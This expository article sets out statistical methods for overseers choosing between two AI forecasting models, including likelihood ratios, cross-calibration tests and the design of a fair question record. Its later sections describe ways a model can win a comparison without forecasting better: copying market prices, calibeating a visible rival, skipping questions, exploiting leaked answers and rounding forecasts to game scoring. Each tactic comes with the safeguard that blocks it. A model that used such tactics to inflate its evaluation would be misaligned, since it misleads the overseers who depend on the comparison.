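The chance that B ever reaches the cutoff of 20 is between 3% and 5%. A quiet week multiplies B's ratio by 1.67, so the ratio is between 20 and 33 when it first passes the cutoff. If it never reaches the cutoff, it shrinks towards zero. Since the ratio must average 1, the chance of reaching the cutoff is between 1/33 and 1/20. Ville's bound is therefore close to exact here, even though B simply answers 50% every week.

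### A score instead of a verdict

An overseer who is still waiting for a verdict has to staff the hospital anyway. Kavaler and Smorodinsky propose a score that is available at every stage. If $f$ and $g$ are the two models' likelihoods so far, A's score is

$$\frac{f}{f+g},$$

and B's score is the rest. After the three weeks at the hospital network, A scores 0.504/(0.504 + 0.112), or 82%, and B scores 18%. A lead of 20 to 1 corresponds to a score of about 95%. If the overseer is sure that exactly one of the models is informed and starts with even odds on which, Bayes' rule makes A's score the probability that it is A.

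Kavaler and Smorodinsky suggest using the scores as the odds of a coin flip that decides whose advice to follow. The overseer could also use them as weights to average the two forecasts. If A forecasts 90% for the fourth week and B forecasts 20%, the weighted forecast is 77%. The likelihood of these averaged forecasts is always (*f* + *g*)/2, which is at least half that of the better model, so the overseer's total log score never falls more than 0.69 behind the better model's. This holds even if neither model is informed. For an overseer who mainly wants usable forecasts, this guarantee may be more useful than a verdict on the models.

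There are many ways to turn two records into a score, and Kavaler and Smorodinsky justify theirs with three axioms. A comparison is *anonymous* if swapping the two forecasters swaps their scores, so that only the forecasts and outcomes matter. It is *error-free* if an informed forecaster is unlikely to end up with a very low score. More exactly, for any $\varepsilon$ under one half and any set of histories on which A's score settles below $\varepsilon$, A's forecasts must give that set at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times the probability that B's forecasts give it. When $\varepsilon$ is 1/21, which corresponds to B leading by 20 to 1, this factor is 1/20, in line with Ville's inequality.

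A comparison is *reasonable* if large differences between the forecasters can affect the score. Specifically, if B gives an event a positive probability and A gives it less than $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times as much, then under B's forecasts there must be some chance both that the event happens and that A's score settles below $\varepsilon$. Always scoring both models 50% is anonymous and error-free but not reasonable. Picking the model with the higher likelihood is anonymous and reasonable but not error-free, as the example with forecasts of 90% and 100% shows.

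The score *f*/(*f* + *g*) satisfies all three axioms, and Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that it is essentially the only one that does. Any other score that satisfies them must settle on the same long-run value, with probability one according to either forecaster. But the axioms restrict only this long-run value, so an overseer who gave both models 50% for the first 100 weeks and used *f*/(*f* + *g*) afterwards would also satisfy them. For a record of realistic length, Ville's inequality seems the stronger reason to use likelihood.

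Statisticians have long used likelihood ratios to choose between hypotheses. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that when two hypotheses are fully specified and the chance of wrongly rejecting one of them is fixed, the most powerful test uses a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. Kavaler and Smorodinsky observe that this approach treats one hypothesis as the status quo and requires complete knowledge of both. An overseer of two models sees only the forecasts they actually made and may have no reason to favour either. If the comparison can end without a verdict, the overseer can also keep the chance of wrongly choosing either model low.

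An overseer who already relies on one model might prefer to treat it as the default. Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe a rule of this kind by Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya, which also uses the likelihood ratio. The rule is for a decision maker who holds one theory and is considering another. They keep the original theory if it is true, and if they switch, they do no worse than if they had kept it.

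### Verdicts that are never wrong

In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's 2017 paper, the comparison must give an informed model no chance of losing. It ranks model A above model B only if the ratio of B's likelihood to A's approaches zero as the record grows without end. If the ratio stays between fixed positive limits, there is no verdict. The axioms in this version are stricter, and again essentially only one comparison satisfies them.

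The drawback is that some contests are never decided, and no other method can avoid this. If the models forecast 70% and 60% in the first week and agree from then on, no later outcome can separate them. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that perfect identification is possible only when the overseer can restrict the forecasters to a suitable set of theories. For any two theories in the set, some feature of the endless record must be certain under one and impossible under the other. Constant chances of 50% and 70% meet this condition, because the share of busy weeks settles at a different value under each.

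A hospital can't use a comparison that never ends, but this one's treatment of early mistakes is worth copying. The result depends only on the forecasts the models eventually make, so early mistakes don't count unless a model gave 0% to something that happened. Kavaler and Smorodinsky wanted this because a forecaster with the right kind of theory may still need data to estimate the theory's parameters.

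A running likelihood ratio gives early forecasts the same weight as later ones. A model that falls 1,000 to 1 behind in its first month, then gains 0.082 nats a week on its rival, takes about 84 weeks to draw level. An overseer who expects the models to need time can announce a trial period and start counting from a ratio of 1 when it ends. The 5% limit still applies if the overseer fixes the starting date in advance. Choosing the date after seeing the results can make either model look better than it is.

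### How much disagreement is enough

Ville's inequality limits the chance that an informed model loses, but it doesn't guarantee that the model wins. To win, the model has to disagree with its rival often enough. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that for any small tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a number $K$ with the following property. If A is informed, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, either the two models' forecasts are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in all but $K$ weeks, or A's score settles above $1-\varepsilon$. In the second case, A's current score is within $\varepsilon$ of every later score, so the overseer gains little by waiting. The same $K$ works for any pair of models and any true probabilities.

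This result and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem rely on earlier work about reputation. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) studies a long-lived player whose opponents can't observe its strategy perfectly and have to infer it from results. The paper uses supermartingales, processes whose expected next value is never above the current one. B's likelihood ratio is a supermartingale when A is informed. Fudenberg and Levine call a supermartingale *active* if, in every period, it has at least some minimum chance of changing by at least some minimum percentage.

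They proved that if an active supermartingale starts at 1 and can't go negative, then with any chosen probability below 1, it will drop below any chosen level by a fixed date and stay there. The date depends only on the level, the chosen probability and how active the process is. This happens because percentage changes that average zero still compound to a loss. For example, a ratio that rises by 40% and then falls by 40% ends up 16% lower. B's ratio hardly moves in weeks when the models nearly agree, so Kavaler and Smorodinsky skip those weeks in their proof and apply the theorem to the rest.

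They prove that $K$ exists without calculating it, but the square root of B's ratio gives a usable figure. If the forecasts $p$ and $q$ differ by $d$, the expected multiplier of the square root is

$$\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)} \;\le\; \sqrt{1-d^2}.$$

When the forecasts differ by 20 points or more, this is at most 0.98. The square root therefore shrinks by at least 2% on average with every such disagreement, although the ratio itself has a constant expected value. Multiplying the square root by a factor that offsets this shrinkage gives another supermartingale, to which Ville's argument applies. With a probability of at least 95%, an informed model therefore leads by at least 20 to 1 from the 221st such disagreement onward. For gaps of at least 50 points, 32 questions are enough, while gaps of 10 points may require 895.

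These figures hold against any rival on any subject, so they are pessimistic for most real contests. With constant forecasts of 70% and 50%, also 20 points apart, the informed model already had a 92% chance of such a lead in week 100. The figures also show why an overseer should count disagreements as well as questions, since a thousand questions on which the models differ by a point or two may not be enough for a verdict.

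### When neither model is informed

The limits on wrong verdicts all assume that one of the models is informed, which an overseer of two AI models will rarely be able to establish. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's rain example, with a fair coin and constant forecasts of 60% and 10%, a wet day multiplies the 60% forecaster's lead by 6, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.44. Its expected gain is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 0.49$$

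nats a day, so it typically passes a cutoff of 20 in about a week. Its score approaches 100% as the record grows, although its forecasts are wrong every day. Someone who always said 50% would beat it, but by only 0.02 nats a day, so that contest would take far longer.

The 5% limit can fail here too. Each dry day multiplies the 10% forecaster's ratio by 2.25, so four dry days at the start put it ahead by 25.6 to 1. With a fair coin, this happens one time in 16, so the overseer has at least a 6.25% chance of preferring the worse forecaster. The overseer also cannot tell from the ratio that the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

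When both models are wrong, likelihood favours the one with the better expected log score, which isn't always the one whose forecast is closer to the true probability. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10% and the models forecast 20% and 1%. The 1% forecast is off by nine points and the 20% forecast by ten, but the model that forecast 20% scores about 0.11 nats per question better on average. The 1% forecast scores slightly better each time the event doesn't happen and much worse when it does. For a hospital that would rather book too many staff than too few, this is probably the right preference. A user for whom false alarms are the bigger problem might choose the model that forecast 1%.

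Winning the comparison therefore shows that a model did better than its rival on the questions they both answered, but not that it is informed. The overseer can keep bringing in new challengers, and a model that beats many strong ones deserves more trust than one that beats a single weak one. But the 60% forecaster could beat any number of rivals who say 10% without its forecasts being any closer to the truth.

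## Checking calibration where the two models disagree

A likelihood ratio ranks the 60% forecaster above the 10% forecaster but doesn't show that both are wrong. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test can show this. The overseer sorts the questions into cells, one for each pair of forecasts, and checks how often the event happened in each cell. In the rain example, every day falls into the same cell because the forecasts are always 60% and 10%. It rains on half of the days, so both forecasters fail the test.

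Feinberg and Stewart illustrate the idea with two experts who forecast the probability that unemployment will rise. In the periods when one expert said 40% and the other said 30%, unemployment can't have risen both 40% and 30% of the time, so if the disagreement recurs often enough, at least one expert must fail the test. An ordinary calibration test would mix these periods with all the others in which the first expert said 40%, and the errors could cancel out.

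Two models can each be calibrated and still both fail. Suppose A reads flu reports and B reads the school calendar, and each source points to a busy week half the time, independently of the other. The chance of a busy week is 90% if both sources point that way, 50% if one does and 10% if neither does. Each model forecasts 70% when its own source points to a busy week and 30% otherwise. On average, 400 questions would look like this:

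| A's forecast | B's forecast | Questions | Busy weeks | Share busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 70% | 30% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A said 70% on 200 questions and 140 of those weeks were busy, so A is perfectly calibrated, and so is B. But each is off by 20 points in every cell of the table. A likelihood comparison handles this case badly because the ratio moves only when the models disagree, and then it is equally likely to move toward either one. A model that wins four more of these disagreements than it loses leads by about 30 to 1, past a cutoff of 20. One of the models reaches that lead after 32 questions on average, and chance determines which. The table shows that both models are missing something. It also gives the overseer better forecasts. Using 90% when both models say 70%, 50% when they disagree,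 and 10% when both say 30% would beat either model by about 0.10 nats per question.

### The formal test and who passes it

Feinberg and Stewart divide the scale from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal bins, with $n$ at least five. In every period each model names a bin, without seeing the other's choice for that period. Let $f_T(i,j)$ be the share of events that happened, up to period $T$, among the questions where A named bin $i$ and B named bin $j$. A passes if

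$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\left|\,f_T(i,j)-\frac{2i-1}{2n}\,\right|\le\frac{1}{2n}$$

for every cell that keeps recurring forever. The fraction $(2i-1)/2n$ is the midpoint of A's bin and $1/2n$ is half the bin's width, so the frequency has to end up inside the bin that A named. B's condition has $j$ in place of $i$. Neighbouring bins share a boundary, so with ten bins, forecasts of 35% and 45% can both survive if the event happens exactly 40% of the time. A disagreement guarantees a failure only if the two bins don't touch.

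An informed model passes this check with probability one, whatever the other models do. This follows from Dawid's calibration theorem with a small change to the proof, because the rival's forecast is fixed before the outcome is known.

Suppose A is informed and B is not. If their forecasts fell infinitely often in bins that don't touch, some pair of such bins would recur forever, because there are only finitely many pairs. At most one model can pass in the cell for that pair, and A passes with probability one. B can therefore pass only if, from some week onward, its forecasts stay in the same bin as A's or an adjacent one. This has a chance of happening only if, after some finite history, B's forecasts are very likely to stay close to the truth forever. Feinberg and Stewart prove that, for any strategy B might use, this is possible only for a "category one" set of true distributions.

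### What "category one" means

*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* explains that mathematicians have two notions of a set small enough to ignore. One is a set with probability zero. The other is a meagre, or category one, set. Whether a set is meagre depends on which theories lie near each other.

Two theories are near each other here if they give almost the same probabilities to every event up to some distant date. A set of theories is nowhere dense if every neighbourhood contains a smaller one with no member of the set. Feinberg and Stewart note that the probabilities of events up to any finite date can never rule out theories outside such a set. A category one set is the union of a possibly infinite list of nowhere dense sets.

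Their proof shows why the theories that B can track are so sparse. For any theory B can track, we can construct another that gives the same chances for the next thousand weeks, then gives 0% wherever the original gives 50% or more and 100% wherever it gives less. The two theories are very close, and a longer delay would make them even closer, but B can't track both.

B may still be likely to pass. *Measure and category* (2013), a set of lecture notes from Tel Aviv University, gives an example with coin flips. If the coin is fair, the share of heads settles at one half with probability one. But for all sequences outside a category one set, the share keeps swinging between values close to 0% and values close to 100%. The sequences on which the share settles therefore form a category one set that has probability one.

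A hospital could run into the same problem. Suppose B repeats whatever A forecast last week. If the true chance of a busy week never changes, B passes without analysing any hospital data. Theories with a constant chance form a category one set, which is small in a topological sense, but one of them may describe a hospital with steady admissions well. Feinberg and Stewart chose category one because there is no natural way to spread probability evenly over all possible theories, so they can't state what share of theories B would pass under. Their result rules out a strategy that passes under every theory, but an overseer can't use it to calculate the risk that an uninformed model passes at a particular hospital.

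### A strict version for when nobody is informed

Even if neither model is informed, one can pass by knowing the other's strategy. Feinberg and Stewart therefore ask whether several uninformed models can all pass at once, and tighten the test to prevent this. In the strict version, the bins no longer share boundaries, so a frequency of exactly 40% belongs only to the bin that starts at 40%.

Two models can then pass together only if they name the same bin in all but finitely many periods. If they randomize independently, they can keep matching forever only if both become very likely to follow the same path of forecasts. At that point they are in effect using a fixed rule, and a fixed rule is calibrated only on a category one set of outcome sequences. So, except under a category one set of true distributions, all but one of the uninformed models will fail with probability one, however many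 there are. The result assumes that the models can't correlate their random choices, since otherwise they could act as a single forecaster.

However, the strict test fails some informed models. Suppose there are ten bins and the true chance in week *t*, from the third week on, is 10% minus $e^{-t}$. It rises from 5.0% in week 3 to 9.995% in week 10 but never reaches 10%. An informed model therefore always chooses the 0–10% bin, but the long-run frequency is exactly 10%, which belongs to the 10–20% bin. Some failures of this kind are hard to avoid. Foster and Vohra report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that if a comparative test has to pass any forecaster who knows the truth, several ignorant forecasters can pass it independently of one another, whatever the data. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, make a similar trade-off to test a single forecaster. Their calibration-based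 test can't be manipulated, but it fails informed forecasters under a category one set of true distributions.

Few overseers will encounter a probability that gradually approaches a boundary in this way. They should worry more about the model that passes the strict test, because the test guarantees that the others fail but doesn't show that the passing model is informed.

### How many questions fill the cells

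Ten bins for each of two models make 100 cells, and most questions fall in a few of them because competent models tend to agree. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the models' predictions fall in the same bin for 600, in neighbouring bins for 300 and in bins two steps apart for 100, with the questions in each group spread evenly across its cells. The last column below gives the approximate 95% margin of error for an event that happens about half the time.

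| Distance between the bins | Cells | Questions | Questions per cell | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bin | 10 | 600 | 60 | ±13 points |
| One step | 18 | 300 | 17 | ±24 points |
| Two steps | 16 | 100 | 6 | ±39 points |
| Three or more | 56 | 0 | 0 | – |

The cells that could distinguish the two models contain the fewest questions. The overseer needs about 385 questions in a cell to reduce the margin of error to 5 points, which is half the width of a bin. Getting that many in each cell of the third row would require roughly 62,000 questions in total.

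Five bins of 20 points each give 25 cells, 13 of which contain questions in this example. The eight cells where the models disagree now hold about 29 questions each. A margin of error of half a bin, or 10 points, requires only 96 per cell, or about 3,300 questions in total. But about 170 of the 400 disagreements no longer count as disagreements, because forecasts such as 22% and 38% now share a bin. Larger errors also go undetected with wide bins. The forecaster who says 60% every day about a fair coin would pass, since the bin from 40% to 60% contains both the forecast and the true frequency.

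An informed model has a 5% risk of falling outside a 95% margin by chance in each cell, so across 13 cells it would fail at least one about half the time. Widening the margins enough to keep the overall risk near 5% raises the number of questions needed from 3,300 to about 7,000.

Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a test that made no allowance for chance, using five bins, an informed forecaster and a rival who saw only one of the two quantities that determined the true probability. To pass, the informed forecaster had to have the right frequency in every cell that contained any questions. It passed in 11% of runs after 10,000 questions, 33% after 100,000 and 85% after a million. It still failed occasionally after five million, because some pairs of forecasts hardly ever occurred. Applying the definition literally to a finite record is therefore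 a mistake. An overseer should set a minimum number of questions per cell in advance and ignore cells that fall short.

### Regression instead of cells

Strähl and Ziegel (2017) describe a cross-calibrated forecaster as one that makes the best use of its own information and its rivals'. For yes/no questions, this means that the probability of the event, given everyone's forecasts, equals that forecaster's own forecast. They also show that such a forecaster scores better on average than a rival whose forecasts differ, under every strictly proper scoring rule. So if one model is cross-calibrated, it should also win a long enough likelihood comparison.

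Their statistical tests use regressions instead of cells. They designed these tests for forecasts of quantities, such as the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, and report good power in small to moderate samples. The tests check whether the forecasts help predict where the outcome will fall within a model's predicted range. If they do, the model has left information unused.

An overseer with yes/no questions can apply the same idea by fitting

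$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}+c\,\ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B},$$

where $P$ is the chance of the event and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two forecasts. If A is cross-calibrated, *a* is 0, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, so B's forecast adds nothing. With the flu reports and the school calendar, *a* is 0 but *b* and *c* are both about 1.3. Both models fail, and the fitted equation gives the better forecasts of 90%, 50% and 10%. The overseer has to estimate only three numbers, and every disagreement counts, however small. The regression can miss an error confined to one corner of the table, for example if A is too low only when B says more than 90%.

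### Choosing between cross-calibration and the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the better choice when a verdict is needed by a deadline. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee for it holds after a fixed number of clear disagreements, whatever the true probabilities are. Feinberg and Stewart show that cross-calibration will expose an uninformed model in finite time when an informed one is present. But that time depends on the true distribution and the uninformed model's strategy, and they can give no limit that covers every case.

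The likelihood ratio also scales better to many models. With five models, five running totals are enough to compare every pair, while sorting each model's forecasts into five bins would produce 3,125 joint cells. The overseer can instead check cross-calibration one pair at a time, which requires 250 cells. This is legitimate because, as Strähl and Ziegel prove, a model that is cross-calibrated against a whole group is also cross-calibrated against each member. But checking pairs can miss errors that show up only when several rivals' forecasts are combined.

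*On Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) ranks a model that passes a cross-calibration test above one that fails, and otherwise ranks neither higher. This never puts an uninformed model above an informed one, but it can ignore decisive evidence. If B gives 0% to an event in the first week, the event happens, and both models give the same, correct probabilities from then on, both pass, although the likelihood ratio would have eliminated B at once.

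Small differences inside a bin can matter as much. In another of their examples, an event happens every time. A starts with even odds between "it always happens" and a fair coin, and updates on each outcome. B gives the event a chance of 1 − 1/(*t* + 2) on question *t*. Both models' forecasts soon stay in the top bin, and both pass. But B keeps giving some probability to the event not happening, which lowers its likelihood, and the likelihood ratio reaches 20 to 1 in A's favor at question 78. An overseer concerned with rare disasters should use the likelihood ratio, since any practical binning would put 1% and 0.01% in the same bin. Cross-calibration's insensitivity is an advantage when one freak outcome or data-entry error could otherwise decide the comparison.

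Cross-calibration is more useful for finding where a model goes wrong. The hospital can't infer from a likelihood ratio of 50 to 1 for A whether to trust A when it predicts a quiet week and B predicts a busy one. It can judge that from the frequency of busy weeks in that cell, if the cell holds enough questions. The hospital should probably choose between the models by likelihood, then check the winner with the regression or a few wide bins. If the loser's forecasts still help predict outcomes, the hospital should keep paying for both models.

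## Collecting enough fair questions for a verdict

The likelihood ratio and the cross-calibration check both start from an existing record of forecasts and outcomes. Whoever produces that record has to choose questions, collect forecasts and decide when to stop, and carelessness at any of these steps can put the worse model ahead.

### Rules for gathering the record

Both models must answer the same questions. An informed model averages a log score of −0.33 on questions with a true probability of 90%, but −0.69 on questions with a true probability of 50%. If one model answered only the easy set and the other only the hard set, their scores would differ a lot even though both were informed.

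The models shouldn't choose which questions to answer, since each could skip the ones it would probably lose. In the spring 2026 tournament that Metaculus ran for AI forecasting bots, one bot answered only 51 of the 297 scored questions. Its average score would have put it in the top five, but Metaculus ranks bots by total score, so it finished 41st. In a contest between two models, the overseer can announce a default forecast, such as 50%, that replaces any missing answer, because leaving the question out would reward the model for skipping it.

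The overseer can also bias the record by dropping questions after seeing how they turned out. Metaculus had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in that tournament, and most long records will contain a few that nobody can resolve clearly. Whoever annuls a question should not know which model benefits.

Forecasters should not see each other's answers and should answer as close to the same time as possible. Metaculus opened a new question for bots every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. When human professionals got the same question, they had three days to answer, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the human forecasts. A professional who answered on the first day and never updated the forecast therefore had older news than the bots. Two AI models can both answer within minutes, so an overseer can easily avoid this problem.

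The overseer should also fix the version and settings of each model. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one with more reasoning, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. Metaculus also let outside developers update their bots during the season, which makes for better bots, but a bot's final score may then describe several different systems.

Yes/no questions also avoid two scoring problems that arose with numerical ones. Some developers learned to put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making the forecasts more accurate. Metaculus also rejected numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so the bots were not penalized for their worst ones.

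Finally, the overseer needs to choose a stopping rule before the first outcome arrives. Suppose two models are equally good, and the overseer runs an ordinary 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches of questions, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of declaring a winner is about 19%. To avoid this, the overseer can test once, after a number of questions fixed in advance, or use a method that accounts for repeated testing.

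### Winning by repeating the market price

A market price pools what many traders know, so a model that copies the price will usually beat one that forecasts from its own reading. *Not So Fast* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed the results using the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. The baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price, their median was 68.1, slightly worse than the 70.93 they would have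 scored by repeating it unchanged.

The copier's forecasts are better than those of a rival that ignores the market, and an overseer who only wants forecasts on traded questions could use them. But its record is little evidence of how well it would forecast hospital admissions, which nobody trades. To find out whether a model adds anything to the market price, the overseer can enter the price as a third forecaster. This doesn't change the comparison between the two models, because subtracting the price's log score from both models' scores leaves their difference the same.

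A market price used for comparison has to come from the moment of the forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models that have no search tools with the betting site Manifold. Because the closing price reflects news up to the resolution, the paper also uses the last price before each model's training data ended. For the four models with the earliest cutoffs, about 55 of the 208 markets had no such price.

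### Winning by correcting a visible rival

A model can also beat its rival using nothing but the rival's own forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, start from the fact that the Brier score is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{refinement score} + \text{calibration score}.$$

The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among questions that received the same forecast. It is low when the forecaster separates busy weeks from quiet ones well, whatever numbers it assigns them. The calibration score measures how far those numbers are from the actual frequencies. A copier can reuse the forecaster's sorting and correct the numbers, which improves the Brier score by removing its calibration part. Foster and Hart call this calibeating.

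For example, suppose A's forecasts separate busy weeks from quiet ones fairly well but are overconfident. A forecasts a 95% chance of a busy week half of the time and 5% the other half, but 80% of the first group and 20% of the second turn out to be busy. A's Brier score is 0.1825, made up of 0.16 for refinement and 0.0225 for calibration. B has no information about hospitals, but it sees A's forecast each week before giving its own. B then forecasts how often past weeks with the same forecast from A were busy. Once B has learned these frequencies, its Brier score is 0.16, and its log score beats A's by an average of 0.14 nats a week.

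B has to learn the frequencies as it goes. If it uses the (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule separately for each of A's two forecasts, and the outcomes match the stated frequencies, B leads by 20 to 1 after about 45 weeks. The overseer would then prefer B, which has contributed nothing, and B's forecasts would become worthless as soon as the hospital stopped paying for A.

Foster and Hart prove that this simple procedure works against any forecaster and any sequence of outcomes, with an error that shrinks to zero over time. They also show how to calibeat several forecasters at once. The procedure can't gain much on a rival that is already calibrated, and Ville's inequality limits the risk to an informed model to 5%.

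Calibeating depends on seeing the rival's current forecast. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) formally defines it with the rival announcing its forecast before the calibeater answers. Sealed forecasts therefore block it, unless the calibeater can use earlier weeks to predict the rival's forecast. A developer can also apply the correction to its own model before the contest starts, which is a legitimate improvement and leaves less for a rival to exploit.

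### Answers that leak into the test

Live questions take time to resolve, so developers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if the date were earlier. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) describes two ways the answer can leak. A model with search tools can find reports written after the event, and a newer model may have learned the outcome in training. The paper's benchmark uses past Polymarket questions and a frozen copy of public Reddit posts. It shows the model only posts from before a chosen date and compares the model's forecast with the market price on that date.

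Leaks are harder to prevent when models search the live web. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used questions from after the models' training cutoffs and added four safeguards against leaks through search and tools. The search engine filtered pages by date, a language model checked the results for leaks, the data tools returned nothing from after the forecast date, and the system blocked sites that would reveal the answers. A later audit found that 1.5% still leaked.

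Murphy also deliberately let the system search up to the present day, which raised its Brier Index on market questions by 14.0 points. About half of that gain probably came from the market price, which this version could also see and which added 7.1 points without any leak. The remaining 7 points are still more than the differences between most systems in the study.

A few leaked answers can decide a close contest. Suppose two models give identical forecasts on 600 questions, except for nine (1.5%) where one model finds the answer. On those nine, it gives the actual outcome a probability of 99%, while the other model gives it 70%. The likelihood ratio is then about 23 to 1 in favor of the model that found the answers.

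Leaks from training are a particular danger when the two models have different cutoffs. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* labels a question "post-cutoff" if it resolved on or after 30 June 2025, a date chosen to suit the Claude model with the earliest cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a listed cutoff of January 2026, so it could have learned some of these outcomes in training. It scored no better than its predecessor, so any leak gave it little advantage here, but an overseer would do better to use only questions that resolved after the later of the two cutoffs. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned isn't a substitute, as the paper cites work showing that such instructions don't reproduce real ignorance.

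Backtests are useful for rejecting weak models cheaply. For a verdict that matters, the overseer should ask about events that haven't happened yet.

### How many questions a ratio of 20 takes

If A is informed, the average number of questions it needs to lead by 20 to 1 is roughly ln 20, or 3.0, divided by its average gain per question. With a true chance *p* and a rival forecast *q*, this is

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}.$$

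The last column of the table shows how many questions the overseer should plan for to have about a 90% chance of a verdict.

| True chance and A's forecast | B's forecast | A's average gain (nats) | Average number of questions | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.0823 | 36 | 75 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.0216 | 139 | 280 |
| 55% | 50% | 0.0050 | 598 | 1,200 |

The number of questions needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the disagreement, so a disagreement a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many questions. With one question a week, the hospital network would wait eight months on average in the first case and more than eleven years in the last. A stricter cutoff has a smaller effect, since requiring a lead of 100 to 1 instead of 20 to 1 takes only about 50% more questions.

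Comparing models on rare events takes many questions, even when one model's probability is off by a factor of two. If the true chance is 1% and B assigns 2%, A takes about 960 questions on average to build up the lead, and the event will happen in only about ten of them. Even if the event never happens, A takes nearly 300 questions, because each one adds only 0.01 nats.

Finding out what happened can cost more than asking for a forecast, for instance if someone has to audit hospital records. The overseer can save money by resolving only the questions on which the models clearly disagree. The 5% limit still holds as long as the overseer picks those questions from the forecasts alone, before learning any outcomes. The result then applies to those questions, which are the ones where the choice of model matters.

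### Questions that share a cause

The hospital network could collect questions faster by asking about each of its 20 hospitals every week, but one flu outbreak can fill them all at once. Suppose every hospital has a 70% chance of a busy week, and they are always busy or quiet together. A gives each hospital the correct 70% chance, and B gives each 50%. Multiplying the probabilities across hospitals puts A ahead by 837 to 1 after one busy week, but puts B ahead by more than 27,000 to 1 after one quiet week. Quiet weeks happen 30% of the time, so the chance of wrongly favoring B after a single week is far above the 5% limit.

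It failed because the limit holds only if each forecast takes the earlier outcomes into account, and A submitted all 20 forecasts before seeing any outcomes. The overseer could ask the models for a joint forecast covering every combination of busy and quiet hospitals, but 20 hospitals have more than a million combinations.

A simpler solution is to average the 20 differences in log score and count each week as one question. In the example, the week then multiplies A's lead by 1.4 or 0.6, as a single hospital would. This restores the 5% limit no matter how closely the hospitals are related. Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean of the 20 likelihood ratios, which is never larger than their ordinary mean. If A's individual forecasts are correct, the ordinary mean for B against A has an expected value of 1, so B's combined ratio can't grow on average.

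This approach discards a lot of evidence if the hospitals are in fact nearly independent. For an ordinary test of average scores, the overseer can estimate how much information the questions provide. If the score differences of any two hospitals have a correlation of 0.3, 20 hospitals provide about as much information as three independent ones.

Metaculus reduces the weight of some bot questions whose outcomes may be related. In spring 2026, the top ten bots were the same without this weighting, except that the eighth and tenth swapped places. The weighting would matter more in a tournament with many questions about one election or war.

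### Comparing scores question by question

Some questions are much harder than others, and this variation can hide the difference between two models. Murphy found that question difficulty explained 62% of the variance in scores on ForecastBench. A paired analysis averages the question-by-question differences between the two models' scores, so difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. If the whole 62% cancels, a paired comparison needs 38% as many questions per model as a comparison of two separate samples.

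The results for two Claude models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* show the benefit of pairing. On about 1,500 questions, Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193) and Opus 4.6 had 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). The paired difference of 0.009 was statistically significant, in favour of the older model, even though the two intervals overlap.

Both studies calculate their intervals with a paired bootstrap. The analyst draws questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new sample is the same size, keeping the two models' scores on each question together. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the average difference could vary with the choice of questions. Murphy used 5,000 repetitions and found that his system beat Cassi AI's entry by 3.0 points of Brier Index, while Cassi's 0.6-point lead over GPT-5 could easily have been luck.

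The basic bootstrap treats the questions as independent. Murphy's comparison had 791 outcomes but only 400 questions, because some questions covered the same quantity on up to eight dates. An overseer with such data should resample whole groups of related questions.

### Tests that stay valid while the overseer watches

The 5% limit on the likelihood ratio holds even if the overseer checks the ratio repeatedly, but only if one of the models is informed. An overseer who can't assume this needs to test which model has the better expected score.

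The standard test, which Diebold and Mariano introduced in 1995, assumes that the score differences behave the same way throughout the record. Giacomini and White relaxed this assumption in 2006, but their test limits how much past data the forecasters may use and requires outcomes far apart in time to be nearly independent. Choe and Ramdas point out that both tests also need a sample size fixed in advance.

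Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, developed a test that lets the overseer check the results as often as they like. It works like a series of bets. The overseer starts with an imaginary fund of 1 and each week stakes a fixed share of it, say 25%, on A getting the better score. The bet pays in proportion to the score difference, scaled so that the worst possible result for A loses exactly the stake.

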